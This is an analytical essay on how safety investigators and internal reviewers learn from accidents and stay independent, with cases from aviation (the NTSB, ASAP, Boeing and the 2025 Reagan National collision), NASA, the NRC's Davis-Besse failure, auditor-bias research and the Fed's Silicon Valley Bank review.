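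The Board cannot force anyone to carry out its recommendations. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) gives the department's agencies 30 days to answer urgent recommendations and requires regular written updates on any that remain open. But the agencies may consider their legal powers and the department's safety priorities when deciding how long the work should take.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, including 131 in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. When the total was just over 12,100, the Board put its own success rate at almost 82%, AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported. That rate gives a better map the same weight as an expensive new requirement for every cockpit. Success also varies widely among the agencies that receive the recommendations. A journalism centre found that the federal rail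 regulator had acted on only five of 81, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

### How an airline handles a voluntary report

Airline crashes are too rare to reveal most dangers, so airlines also need to hear about mistakes that did no harm. The people who made them are often the only ones who know. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, for which the FAA published its first guidance in January 1997, airline employees can report such mistakes without the usual risk of punishment. A report goes through these steps:

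1. A pilot, mechanic or other employee describes the event, including his or her own part in it, soon after it happens.
2. The airline's programme staff remove the employee's name and send the report to an event review committee. The committee has one member from the company, one from the FAA and usually one from the employee's union.
3. The committee decides whether the programme covers the event, and may interview the employee first. It excludes reports that involve crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. It may accept a late report, a discretion set out in FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020).
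4. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not fine the employee or suspend his or her licence over the mistake. The members then have to agree on what should change, which might be the employee's training or the airline's procedures.
5. The committee closes the case once the employee has completed any corrective action. The airline keeps the information so that it can look for patterns across reports.

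The FAA's *ASAP Reporting Guide* covers the removal of names and the early interviews. All three committee members have a stake in the result, so the committee is not an outside review, but their stakes differ. A company representative who wants to protect a profitable schedule has to persuade a regulator, and a regulator who suspects misconduct has to persuade the union. The reviewers in the CIA and the Israeli army had no such check, since they all worked for the organisation under review. But because the three members need to agree, they may settle for retraining the pilot when they cannot agree to change the schedule.

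According to FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, Sandia Laboratories studied how these committees made decisions in 2000, when the programme was still a trial for pilots at one airline. American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees* presents the results of a later 12-month study. Good committee practice is not evidence that an airline has fewer accidents. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because a rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that employees have begun to trust the programme.

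### What confidentiality costs

Armed forces face a sharper conflict between candour and accountability, since the commanders who need to learn from an accident can also discipline the crew. The US Air Force therefore runs two investigations after a serious accident. A safety board investigates first and can promise witnesses confidentiality. Its interviews and deliberations have safety privilege, so nobody may use them for punishment or lawsuits. It passes the physical evidence and flight data to a separate accident board, which interviews the witnesses again without promising confidentiality and writes a public report.

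A pilot can admit to the safety board that he misread an instrument, and the Air Force can warn other crews without waiting to prove that the pilot was at fault. But he may refuse to repeat the admission to the accident board. The crew's families and Congress then read an account that lacks the frankest testimony, and they cannot check whether the Air Force followed the safety board's confidential advice.

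The Safety Board's arrangement is more open. Anyone can read its reports and recommendations, but US law bars lawyers from using the reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. This seems the better model where the public bears much of the risk. Confidential reviews can also leak, as the US intelligence agencies learned in 1975.

Openness also has a drawback, because a public investigator cannot protect witnesses from their employer. The Board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), gave Congress the Board's full analysis of the Washington collision in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Some air traffic staff had spoken to its investigators only because they had retired or were about to. One safety specialist waited until her retirement was final, then described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices and events that staff should have reported but did not. At the public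 hearing, the Board had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because it was concerned that the managers' presence was influencing answers.

A no-blame investigation also doesn't make it safe to neglect the procedures meant to hold people accountable. The FAA took almost three and a half hours to decide that three of the tower staff needed drug and alcohol tests, and by then they had gone home. It tested them for drugs about 18 hours or more after the collision and never tested them for alcohol. The Board found no sign that any of them was impaired, but timely alcohol tests might have let it rule out impairment definitively.

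### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing introduced a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021 and added an ombudsperson in 2022. Congress also required the FAA to have outside experts examine the company's safety management. The experts began in March 2023, held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* contains their 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

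Boeing had set up reporting channels but had not properly separated them from the power to punish. Managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports, even those from their own chain of command. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and mostly preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the concerns in the company's safety system. Employees who did file reports often never learned the outcome. In Washington state, Boeing, the FAA and the machinists' union had a joint programme like the airlines', and the panel wanted one at every Boeing site.

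The panel was also concerned about the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who inspect aircraft and approve designs on the FAA's behalf, and who sometimes have to rule against the company that pays them. Boeing had moved their organisation away from the design engineers and business units, which the panel thought reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries or furlough rankings. Some of these employees had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. FAA staff also described interference from their own managers, who in some cases had made agreements with Boeing that overruled these employees without consulting them.

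The panel asked Boeing for measurements that would show whether the reforms to this group had worked, and Boeing supplied none. The company counted who completed its safety training but did not measure what they learned. Product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual incentive award in 2022.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, and people with grievances may have been more eager to talk. One member, the MIT lecturer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in one of the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. His loss could have made him harsher. But the most serious criticisms concern reporting lines and who investigates whom, which Boeing could have disproved with documents. The panel also acknowledged some progress, praising a scheme that trained groups of employees to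 explain safety management to their colleagues.

Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents, but serious quality problems at Boeing became public while the panel was working. In January 2024 the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Safety Board later attributed this to Boeing's failure to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight.

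Boeing responded to the experts that it had taken important steps but had "more work to do", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency said in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it was tracking the completion of each one. Tracking completion cannot show whether mechanics now trust Speak Up. The regular staff surveys that the panel recommended would be better evidence, especially if someone outside the company ran them.

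### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to runway 33. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

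The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of this route, and its failure to review the route and act on recommendations, as part of the probable cause. The Board also faulted the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the airliner and the Army for not telling its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Findings like these are hard to distinguish from blame, even though the Board does not decide guilt or damages. Similar criticism led Congress to separate the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974.

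Homendy's testimony lists several sources that had recorded the danger near the airport:

| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |
| The FAA's automated risk system | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
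| Radar data for two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |
| Collision warnings in cockpits | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month instructing pilots to take evasive action |

The automated system's encounters add up to the 15,214 "close-proximity events" that FlightGlobal reported in March 2025. Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA’s safety management system* later called them near misses, which is too strong. Two aircraft almost a mile apart may be in no danger, and pilots around Washington routinely kept clear of one another by sight. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are more alarming. Investigators searched these records already knowing where the collision had happened, so the pattern would have been less obvious beforehand.

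The controllers' proposals are better evidence that the FAA could have foreseen the danger, because they predate the collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. The group recommended moving it again in later years. Its members recalled that senior managers gave them little explanation for not adopting the idea. The group also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for dangers on the ground. FAA rules required a yearly review of the route chart, but the agency could not show that anyone had done one.

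The FAA's automated system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them did not classify any as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule, which makes sense for enforcement but is a poor way to find danger, since two aircraft can nearly collide while everyone follows the procedures. The reviewers also did not normally look up the candid, voluntary reports that aviation had worked to encourage. Tower controllers filed about 40 of these a year from 2011 to 2023 and said they felt comfortable doing so, despite the fear of retaliation elsewhere in the air traffic organisation.

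Other organisations that might have reduced the danger lacked the information. The airline could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its brigade safety manager knew of no near-miss reports about other aircraft near the airport. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their flights were setting off warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it shows that an organisation can learn from near misses when it hears about them.

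In November 2024 the FAA had also rejected the Board's advice to require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and can warn pilots about nearby traffic. That advice concerned air tours and other small passenger operations, so accepting it would not necessarily have put the equipment in the airliner. Still, the Board counted the FAA's failure to carry out such recommendations among the factors contributing to the collision. The Board found through simulation that a system of this kind would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received.

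### What the FAA has changed since

In March 2025 the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts and restricted the use of two runways during certain helicopter flights. The Board judged that this went further than its urgent recommendation. The FAA also began using data on close encounters to look for conflicts at other airports. In January 2026 it told the Board that it had analysed the remaining routes around Reagan National in depth, but it had not handed over the analysis when the Board reported.

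The FAA's reorganisation is a larger change. The FAA says it creates a new safety oversight office and a single safety management system so that different parts of the agency can share data more freely. Freer sharing would address one of the main weaknesses the Board found. But the FAA had already set up an office in 2004 to oversee air traffic control safety independently, and that did not prevent the failures around Washington. The agency also reassigned the tower's managers after the collision, which the Board thought inconsistent with a healthy safety culture. An organisation must be able to replace managers who perform badly, but here the resistance to moving the route had come from above the tower.

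In May 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency was making progress on 19 of the Board's 35 recommendations to it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026). AINonline (2026) reported that he conceded "we can do better" and that it was not yet clear whether the Board would accept the FAA's approach to many of them. The FAA has put off changing the hourly limit on arrivals until it completes an analysis in 2027, according to The Air Current.

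Congress has not settled the cockpit equipment question either. The Senate passed one bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. That summer, the Board was still urging the two chambers to reconcile the bills. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) insisted that all 50 of the Board's recommendations were necessary to prevent another such accident.

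One of the 50 recommendations is that the Secretary of Transportation convene an independent panel on the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation. The Air Current reported that the department and its inspector general had agreed to an audit. The auditors will need candid answers from current employees, but some former employees spoke freely only after they had retired.

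## Do safety offices created after accidents stay independent?

NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, each created an independent safety office after an accident. Like the FAA's office, these failed to prevent later trouble. Seventeen years after NASA created its office, investigators found that the agency's safety organisations lacked independence. The NRC abolished its office after twenty years. Saving money played a part in both cases, but it is much harder to show that the loss of independence caused the later failures.

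### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, heard many hours of testimony before it realised that nobody had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the day before launch between NASA's Marshall centre and Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown also had no safety representative.

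NASA apparently relaxed after the shuttle's early flights succeeded. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that safety work declined after NASA completed the test flights and declared the shuttle operational. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commissioners were also concerned that NASA was downgrading safety while pressure to launch more shuttles was growing.

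They recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The office would have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff to use that authority, and no responsibility for running programmes. NASA set up an Office of Safety, Reliability, Maintainability and Quality Assurance under George Rodney, who came from the aerospace company Martin Marietta. In February 1988, his office published *Lessons Learned From Challenger*, which drew lessons for all of the agency's programmes, and a companion report for the planned space station.

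The new office had the right reporting line, but its effectiveness would depend on whether NASA kept paying for enough safety engineers and whether programme managers had to listen to them.

### What the Columbia investigators found

The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget cuts had deprived NASA's safety system of resources, independence and authority. It also traced complacency, poor communication and a rush to meet self-imposed deadlines to the time of Challenger. Flawed practices had "continued for 20 years", according to Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003).

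The Board blamed NASA's managers, but it also concluded that the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had put the agency under pressure over money and schedules. NASA had come to measure its success by cutting costs and meeting schedules, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. A safety office that reports to the administrator has little protection from this kind of pressure, because the administrator is under it too.

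The Board wanted an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's requirements and any waivers of them, so that the programme could not excuse itself from a requirement that threatened to delay a launch. It also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety oversight at every level.

That second proposal closely resembles what the Rogers Commission requested in 1986. Either NASA never fully gave its safety office the authority the Commission wanted, or it later took some of that authority away. The findings on budget cuts suggest that the office lost at least some of it later. The difference matters because an office that never had much power needs a better design, while one that lost its power needs protection from future managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had no confidence that other corrective actions would make the shuttle safer without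 the changes it recommended, and it predicted that people inside NASA would resist those changes.

NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. That September, the House Committee on Science discussed the centre, among other subjects, in its hearing *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003). Engineers outside a programme can check its analysis, so safety staff do not have to trust the programme's calculations. As with other review bodies, these engineers' independence depends on who controls their budget and who can request a check. They also need to record disagreements so that later investigators can see how managers responded.

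### The Starliner review

NASA's decisions came under scrutiny again after the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule launched on 5 June 2024 for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Its propulsion system malfunctioned and it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre, and the two astronauts spent about nine months in space. A NASA investigation team formed in 2025 completed its report that November, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*.

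NASA published the Starliner report on 19 February 2026. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that investigators found serious weaknesses in NASA's oversight of the project and in the propulsion system. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space" (NASA Watch, *Boeing Starliner*, 2026). He told staff that decision-making and leadership were a more troubling failure than the hardware, according to *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*. He promised to hold leaders accountable but did not say how.

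The investigation was NASA's own, and NASA decided when to release it, though some news outlets called it independent. Isaacman was new to the job, so he could criticise the earlier decisions without criticising himself. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that Congress was also due to hear from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a long-established body that oversees NASA's crewed spacecraft. This gave legislators a source of information other than the agency's management.

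NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The three events were not necessarily equally grave, since the categories do not depend on injuries alone. A mishap's class is supposed to determine the type of investigation, but NASA announced this classification after the investigators had finished.

The Engineering and Safety Center was about twenty years old when Starliner flew, so its existence was not enough to prevent the errors, but this does not show that the centre was responsible for them. Managers might have excluded its engineers, received poor advice from them or rejected good advice, and each problem would need a different remedy.

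### The nuclear operating-data office

In 1972 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, set up an Office of Operations Evaluation to study the reports that nuclear plants filed when something went wrong. The NRC dismantled the office in a reorganisation three years later and then paid much less attention to such reports. It later created another office to study operating experience. This history comes from an attachment to *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* (Callan, 1998), a proposal by the NRC's executive director.

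In 1978 congressional auditors found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no systematic way to learn from operating experience. The commissioners asked for a briefing in February 1979, but the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania happened on 28 March, before they received it. Investigators discovered that two almost identical events had preceded the accident. One happened in 1974 at Beznau in Switzerland, and the NRC learned of it only after Three Mile Island. The other happened in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The NRC had analysed that event, though not thoroughly, and the lessons never reached the company that ran Three Mile Island.

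In July 1979 the NRC's commissioners approved what became the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data. It was separate from the staff who licensed and inspected plants and reported to the agency's executive director. Its analysts looked for patterns across plants, passed on lessons and assessed how well the NRC's programmes worked. The commissioners also told the other offices to keep analysing operating data themselves. They knew this would duplicate work and thought the duplication necessary.

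A reorganisation in 1987 made the data office larger but less specialised, adding emergency response, performance indicators and technical training. By 1998, training and emergency response made up 53 of its 88 headquarters posts. When NRC managers decided to put all the agency's training under the human resources office, they had another reason to doubt that the data office was worth keeping.

### Why the NRC abolished it

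On 1 October 1998, Callan sent the commissioners a plan to dissolve the office. They had already endorsed dissolving it during a budget review, so the main question was where its work would go. He argued that merging similar functions would reduce overheads. He also thought the case for a separate office of that size had weakened since 1979, because plants now filed better reports, NRC inspectors paid more attention to operating events, and the nuclear industry had its own institute for sharing lessons.

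These were sensible reasons, but the planned savings were small. The plan would cut the budget for the transferred work from about $9.9 million in fiscal year 1999 to $9.0 million in fiscal year 2000 and eliminate 12 of the 88 posts.

| Work | Receiving office | Posts, 1999 | Posts, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing operating experience | Research | 30 | 24 |
| Emergency response and investigations | Executive director's organisation | 25 | 21 |
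| Technical training | Human resources | 28 | 26 |
| Reactor event reports and rule-making | Reactor licensing | 3 | 3 |
| Other functions | Two offices | 2 | 2 |

Half of the cuts fell on the analysis of operating experience, the office's original purpose. An independent check is easy to mistake for waste because it repeats another office's work. An NRC review in 1994 had found some overlap useful because it made the agency less likely to mishandle an event. A second review, in December 1998, focused on efficiency and recommended eliminating several of the office's databases and screening procedures.

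The commissioners approved the plan that month on the condition that the work remain independent of licensing. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) records that they also wanted the former office's reactor analysts to be able to take urgent safety concerns straight to the director of research. The NRC (1998) announced the office's abolition as part of a reorganisation that would cut its senior executive posts from 199 to 174. The office's annual report on operating experience also ended, according to the NRC's *Sources of Information Previously Published in the AEOD Annual Report* (1999).

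By 2002 the commissioners' condition had much less effect. The research office generally did not begin a study of operating data unless the reactor-licensing office asked for one, so the analysts largely depended on the licensing office to choose their subjects, even though they worked outside it.

### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container around the nuclear fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that carry control rods through the lid. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, which held back the pressure even though it wasn't designed to.

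The NRC's executive director formed a task force to find out why the agency had not prevented the damage. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the event had been preventable. American plants had reported corrosion from leaks for more than 30 years and leaks in nozzles made of this alloy for more than 15. In 1993 the NRC and the industry had considered whether a leaking nozzle could badly corrode a reactor lid, but they thought it unlikely because they assumed inspectors would notice a leak before it did much harm.

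Nobody had checked that assumption. Tests in the early 1990s indicated that the acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, enough to penetrate this lid in less than the two years between Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdowns. Some NRC staff knew about the tests, but most did not.

French regulators had taken the danger more seriously. After they found a cracked nozzle at the Bugey plant in 1991, they required plants to remove the insulation and inspect the lid at every refuelling. They also required electromagnetic tests for invisible cracks. American regulators and companies had looked at the French evidence but in some cases decided it did not apply to US plants.

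The NRC also missed signs at Davis-Besse itself. Its senior inspector at the plant learned of acid deposits on the lid in spring 2000 but did not tell his supervisor or investigate further. Regional managers were preoccupied with other plants they considered more troubled. Nine project managers handled the plant's licensing between 1990 and 2001, and the three assigned after 1999 had not visited it until shortly before the review.

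In late 2001, after other plants of the same type had found dangerous cracks, the NRC prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December. The company offered more information and precautions, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February. NRC officials considered whether a nozzle might fail, but not whether acid might be corroding the reactor's lid. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), a set of working notes, records three staff votes for shutdown and 10 to 13 for continued operation. The NRC's letter to the company did not explain the analysis behind the decision.

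### Did abolishing the office cause the failure?

The working notes also compare the data office, which had once had more than 80 full-time staff, with the research office, which by the time of the notes had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working on operating experience. The two figures probably do not count the same kind of work, so they cannot show how far the analysis had shrunk. The larger figure includes trainers and emergency staff, and the plan for 2000 had provided 24 posts for analysing operating experience.

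The dates also weaken the case that abolishing the office caused the failure. It existed for most of the 1990s, when the NRC set aside the French evidence and accepted the industry's untested assumption, and it was responsible for the NRC's programme on foreign operating experience. If it failed to get the French warnings taken seriously then, there is little reason to assume that it would have succeeded in 2001.

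Abolishing the office may still have made the failure harder to catch. Cracks discovered in spring 2001 at the Oconee plant in South Carolina gave the NRC a new reason to re-examine the old evidence, but by then no separate office had that job. Independent analysts might have connected the cracks with the corrosion tests, or they might have concentrated on the cracks, as everyone else did. The task force found that the NRC had not systematically assessed how the cuts affected its ability to learn from experience.

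The task force recommended that the NRC evaluate its ability to carry out long-term reviews and consider a central clearing house for operating experience, but it did not ask the agency to restore the data office. Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The data office had existed to provide a check on the part of the agency that licenses reactors, but a division of the reactor-licensing office led the work on the recommendation about long-term reviews and operating experience, according to NRC's *Action Plan for Addressing Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (2003).

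### Tracking the lessons

The task force had noticed that some problems at Davis-Besse resembled those described in earlier NRC reviews. A follow-up study in 2004 found that those reviews had been thorough, but the agency had not always carried out their recommendations effectively. Staff had marked some actions complete before finishing them and repeatedly postponed others. Some reforms had worked at first, but the agency later reversed them.

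Loren Plisco, who led the team that designed the NRC's new programme for following up recommendations, described it to the commissioners in *Briefing on Institutionalization and Integration of Agency Lessons Learned* (2006). Previously, the executive director might assign a report with 20 recommendations to an office as a single task, so nobody could later trace what had happened to each one. The programme gave each recommendation its own entry in the tracking system. For the most important lessons, the responsible office also had to identify the root cause and explain how it would keep the remedy in place. A board of senior managers approved the plan and the evidence that the office had carried it out. The office then had to check, perhaps two years later, whether the remedy had worked.

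Plisco's team also wrote down the reasons for the programme's rules. Plisco hoped that future managers would then understand a rule's purpose before changing it. This was a sensible precaution because the agency had undone its own reforms.

The programme could keep a particular remedy in place, but it could not replace an office that looked for new dangers. The responsible office chose its own measures of success and did its own follow-up check, and the managers on the board also worked for the NRC. The entry requirements were strict. Only three items qualified when Plisco's team tested the requirements on a review of the 2005 hurricanes. The NRC (2008) reported that the board admitted two more in November 2007, one on licences for radioactive sources and one on computer contracts. These requirements kept the workload manageable, but the kind of weak warning sign that the NRC missed at Davis-Besse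 might not qualify until after an accident.

### What makes independence fade

It seems plausible that safety offices lose their independence through budget cuts, reorganisations and long periods without accidents. The evidence is strongest for budget pressure. The Columbia investigators blamed it directly, and the NRC gave efficiency as its main reason for abolishing its office. However, the NRC expected to save so little that a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. Its managers also no longer thought a separate office was worth the duplication.

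Both nuclear offices ended in reorganisations, one in 1975 and the other in 1999. A 1987 reorganisation had given the second office more staff and duties, but it also made the office easier to split up later. Adding work to a safety office may therefore make it more vulnerable, even if managers mean to strengthen it.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety offices weaken after years without accidents. NASA's safety work declined after successful test flights, and the NRC abolished its data office two decades after Three Mile Island. But the first nuclear office lasted three years, and the US intelligence post-mortem unit stopped work after about two, so an office can disappear long before people forget why it was created. Callan also argued in 1998 that other safeguards had improved, which is a better reason to close the NRC office than an absence of accidents.

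Like other studies that start from failures, these two histories lack comparison cases. They cannot show how often such offices decline, or how many accidents the offices they describe prevented before weakening. To learn this, researchers would need to follow the budgets, powers and findings of safety offices in many agencies.

Legal protection might help an office last. In the mid-1980s Congress required the NRC to study whether the country needed an independent organisation for nuclear safety. The NRC instead created its own investigation programme in 1985 and later cited the programme to Congress as evidence that it already had that capability. The programme became part of the data office's work, and managers moved it again when they dissolved the office. The commissioners approved Callan's proposal after only about ten weeks. Officials at the Department of Transportation could not dissolve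 the National Transportation Safety Board this way, because Congress made it a separate agency by law.

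## Can insiders review their own organisation credibly?

A law that keeps a review office open cannot make its reviewers impartial about their employer. Insiders have written some harsh accounts of their organisations' failures, and those admissions are usually believable. Insiders are much less reliable when they report that nothing went wrong or explain why something did. Hiring outsiders helps less than one might expect, because they also have reason to please whoever chooses and pays them.

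### How shared incentives distort a review

A reviewer may know the truth but write something milder. The most obvious motive is fear for one's career, as with the Israeli officers who reportedly feared that candour would prevent their promotion. Loyalty can have the same effect even when the reviewer's career is not at risk. Jervis's partner on the CIA's study of Iran had no career left to protect, but he was judging a close friend's work.

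Unconscious bias is harder to detect because the reviewer believes what he writes. He may read an ambiguous email charitably, or stop searching once he has found an innocent explanation. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes much of the harm from such conflicts to this kind of bias rather than to corruption. People who gain from recommending something are more likely to recommend it, while believing they have been objective.

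Reviewers can also share an assumption with the people they are judging, even if they have nothing to gain from it. Before the damage at Davis-Besse, both the nuclear industry and its regulator assumed that inspectors would notice a leak before it did much harm. Even an outside reviewer with the same training might well have assumed so too.

Reviewers may slant their findings deliberately, be biased without knowing it, or share the assumptions of the people they review, and these problems need different remedies. The risk of being caught may deter deliberate slanting, but it won't correct a reviewer who is sincerely mistaken. Cutting the reviewer's ties to the people under review should reduce both deliberate slanting and unconscious bias. It does little about shared assumptions, which only someone with different experience is likely to question.

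### Auditors who believe their own bias

Auditors are a useful test case because they are supposed to judge objectively the clients who pay them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people with such a conflict know that they are slanting their judgements, by comparing participants' public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party slanted the private judgements too, which suggests that participants were not just knowingly shading what they said in public.

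The private judgements were biased as well, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments. If so, a reviewer's sincerity is poor evidence that the review is fair. Rewarding accuracy may not help much, because reviewers who already think they are accurate see nothing to correct.

The experiments do not show how large the bias would be in a real post-mortem. It could be larger, because an affiliation created for an experiment is much weaker than one formed over twenty years in the same agency. But professional reviewers have procedures to follow and colleagues who may challenge a draft, which could make it smaller.

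### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can make reviewers more truthful comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this system in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

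Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. This looks more like deliberate misreporting than unconscious bias, because wishful thinking might lower the readings somewhat but would not so regularly put them just under the limit.

For the plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed how the auditors got their work and their pay:

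- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
- A central source paid the auditors, so a plant could not withhold the fee after a bad result.
- Other people carried out back-checks, which repeated some of the auditors' measurements and could expose a false report.

The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants also reduced their emissions. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the case histories from intelligence, spaceflight and nuclear regulation, because the researchers could compare the reformed audits with ordinary ones over the same period.

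The experiment also shows that external auditors are not necessarily independent. The auditors who misreported pollution under the old system all worked for private firms outside the plants, but the plants could choose a different auditor the following year.

Two differences may explain why the reform in Gujarat made auditors more truthful, while an incentive to be objective did not remove the bias in the laboratory. The reform rewarded accuracy, but it also took away the plant's power to choose and pay its auditor, which removed much of the relationship that caused the conflict. The auditors in Gujarat were also probably misreporting deliberately, and the threat of a back-check works best against people who know their numbers are wrong.

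### What carries over to salaried reviewers

Most internal reviewers receive a salary and do not compete for each review, so an organisation would have to adapt the reform.

| Part of the reform | Nearest equivalent inside an organisation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Draw reviewers by lot from a trained pool | Few people may understand a rare technical failure |
| Central payment | Someone outside the line unit decides reviewers' pay and next posts | The same organisation still employs everyone |
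| Back-checks | A second team repeats a random sample of reviews | The team can recheck facts more easily than explanations |

Random assignment suits organisations that investigate many failures, such as health services. It is less practical for a space agency that loses one spacecraft in a decade and has only a few engineers who understand the spacecraft's propulsion system.

Central payment carries over least well to internal review. It worked in Gujarat because the plant being inspected no longer controlled the auditor's income. An intelligence agency can separate its reviewers from the analysts they judge, but the agency itself still has a stake in the verdict. Separation therefore protects reviewers from a vindictive manager better than from pressure to defend the agency.

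Back-checks carry over better, at least for facts. A second team can establish whether reviewers interviewed the right people, read the relevant files and reported them accurately. The panel that graded the Israeli army's investigations did something similar, though not with a random sample. But a second team can't measure why a supervisor hesitated the way it can re-measure pollution. Two honest teams may disagree about the reason, or agree because they share an assumption.

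The fall in emissions may not carry over to internal reviews at all. Plants had reason to pollute less once a regulator could see accurate figures, but a line unit has less reason to change if an internal post-mortem has no consequences. The experiment also tested the parts of the reform together, so its result cannot show how well copying only one of them would work.

### The Federal Reserve judges its own supervision

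The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank shows what capable insiders can achieve and where their account becomes doubtful. According to its *Preface* (Federal Reserve, 2023), the reviewers were staff with expertise in subjects such as supervision, law and economics, and none had directly supervised the bank. They could examine the supervisory record and internal communications, and interview Fed staff. They had about six and a half weeks, and warned that they had written with hindsight and that a longer study might reach different conclusions.

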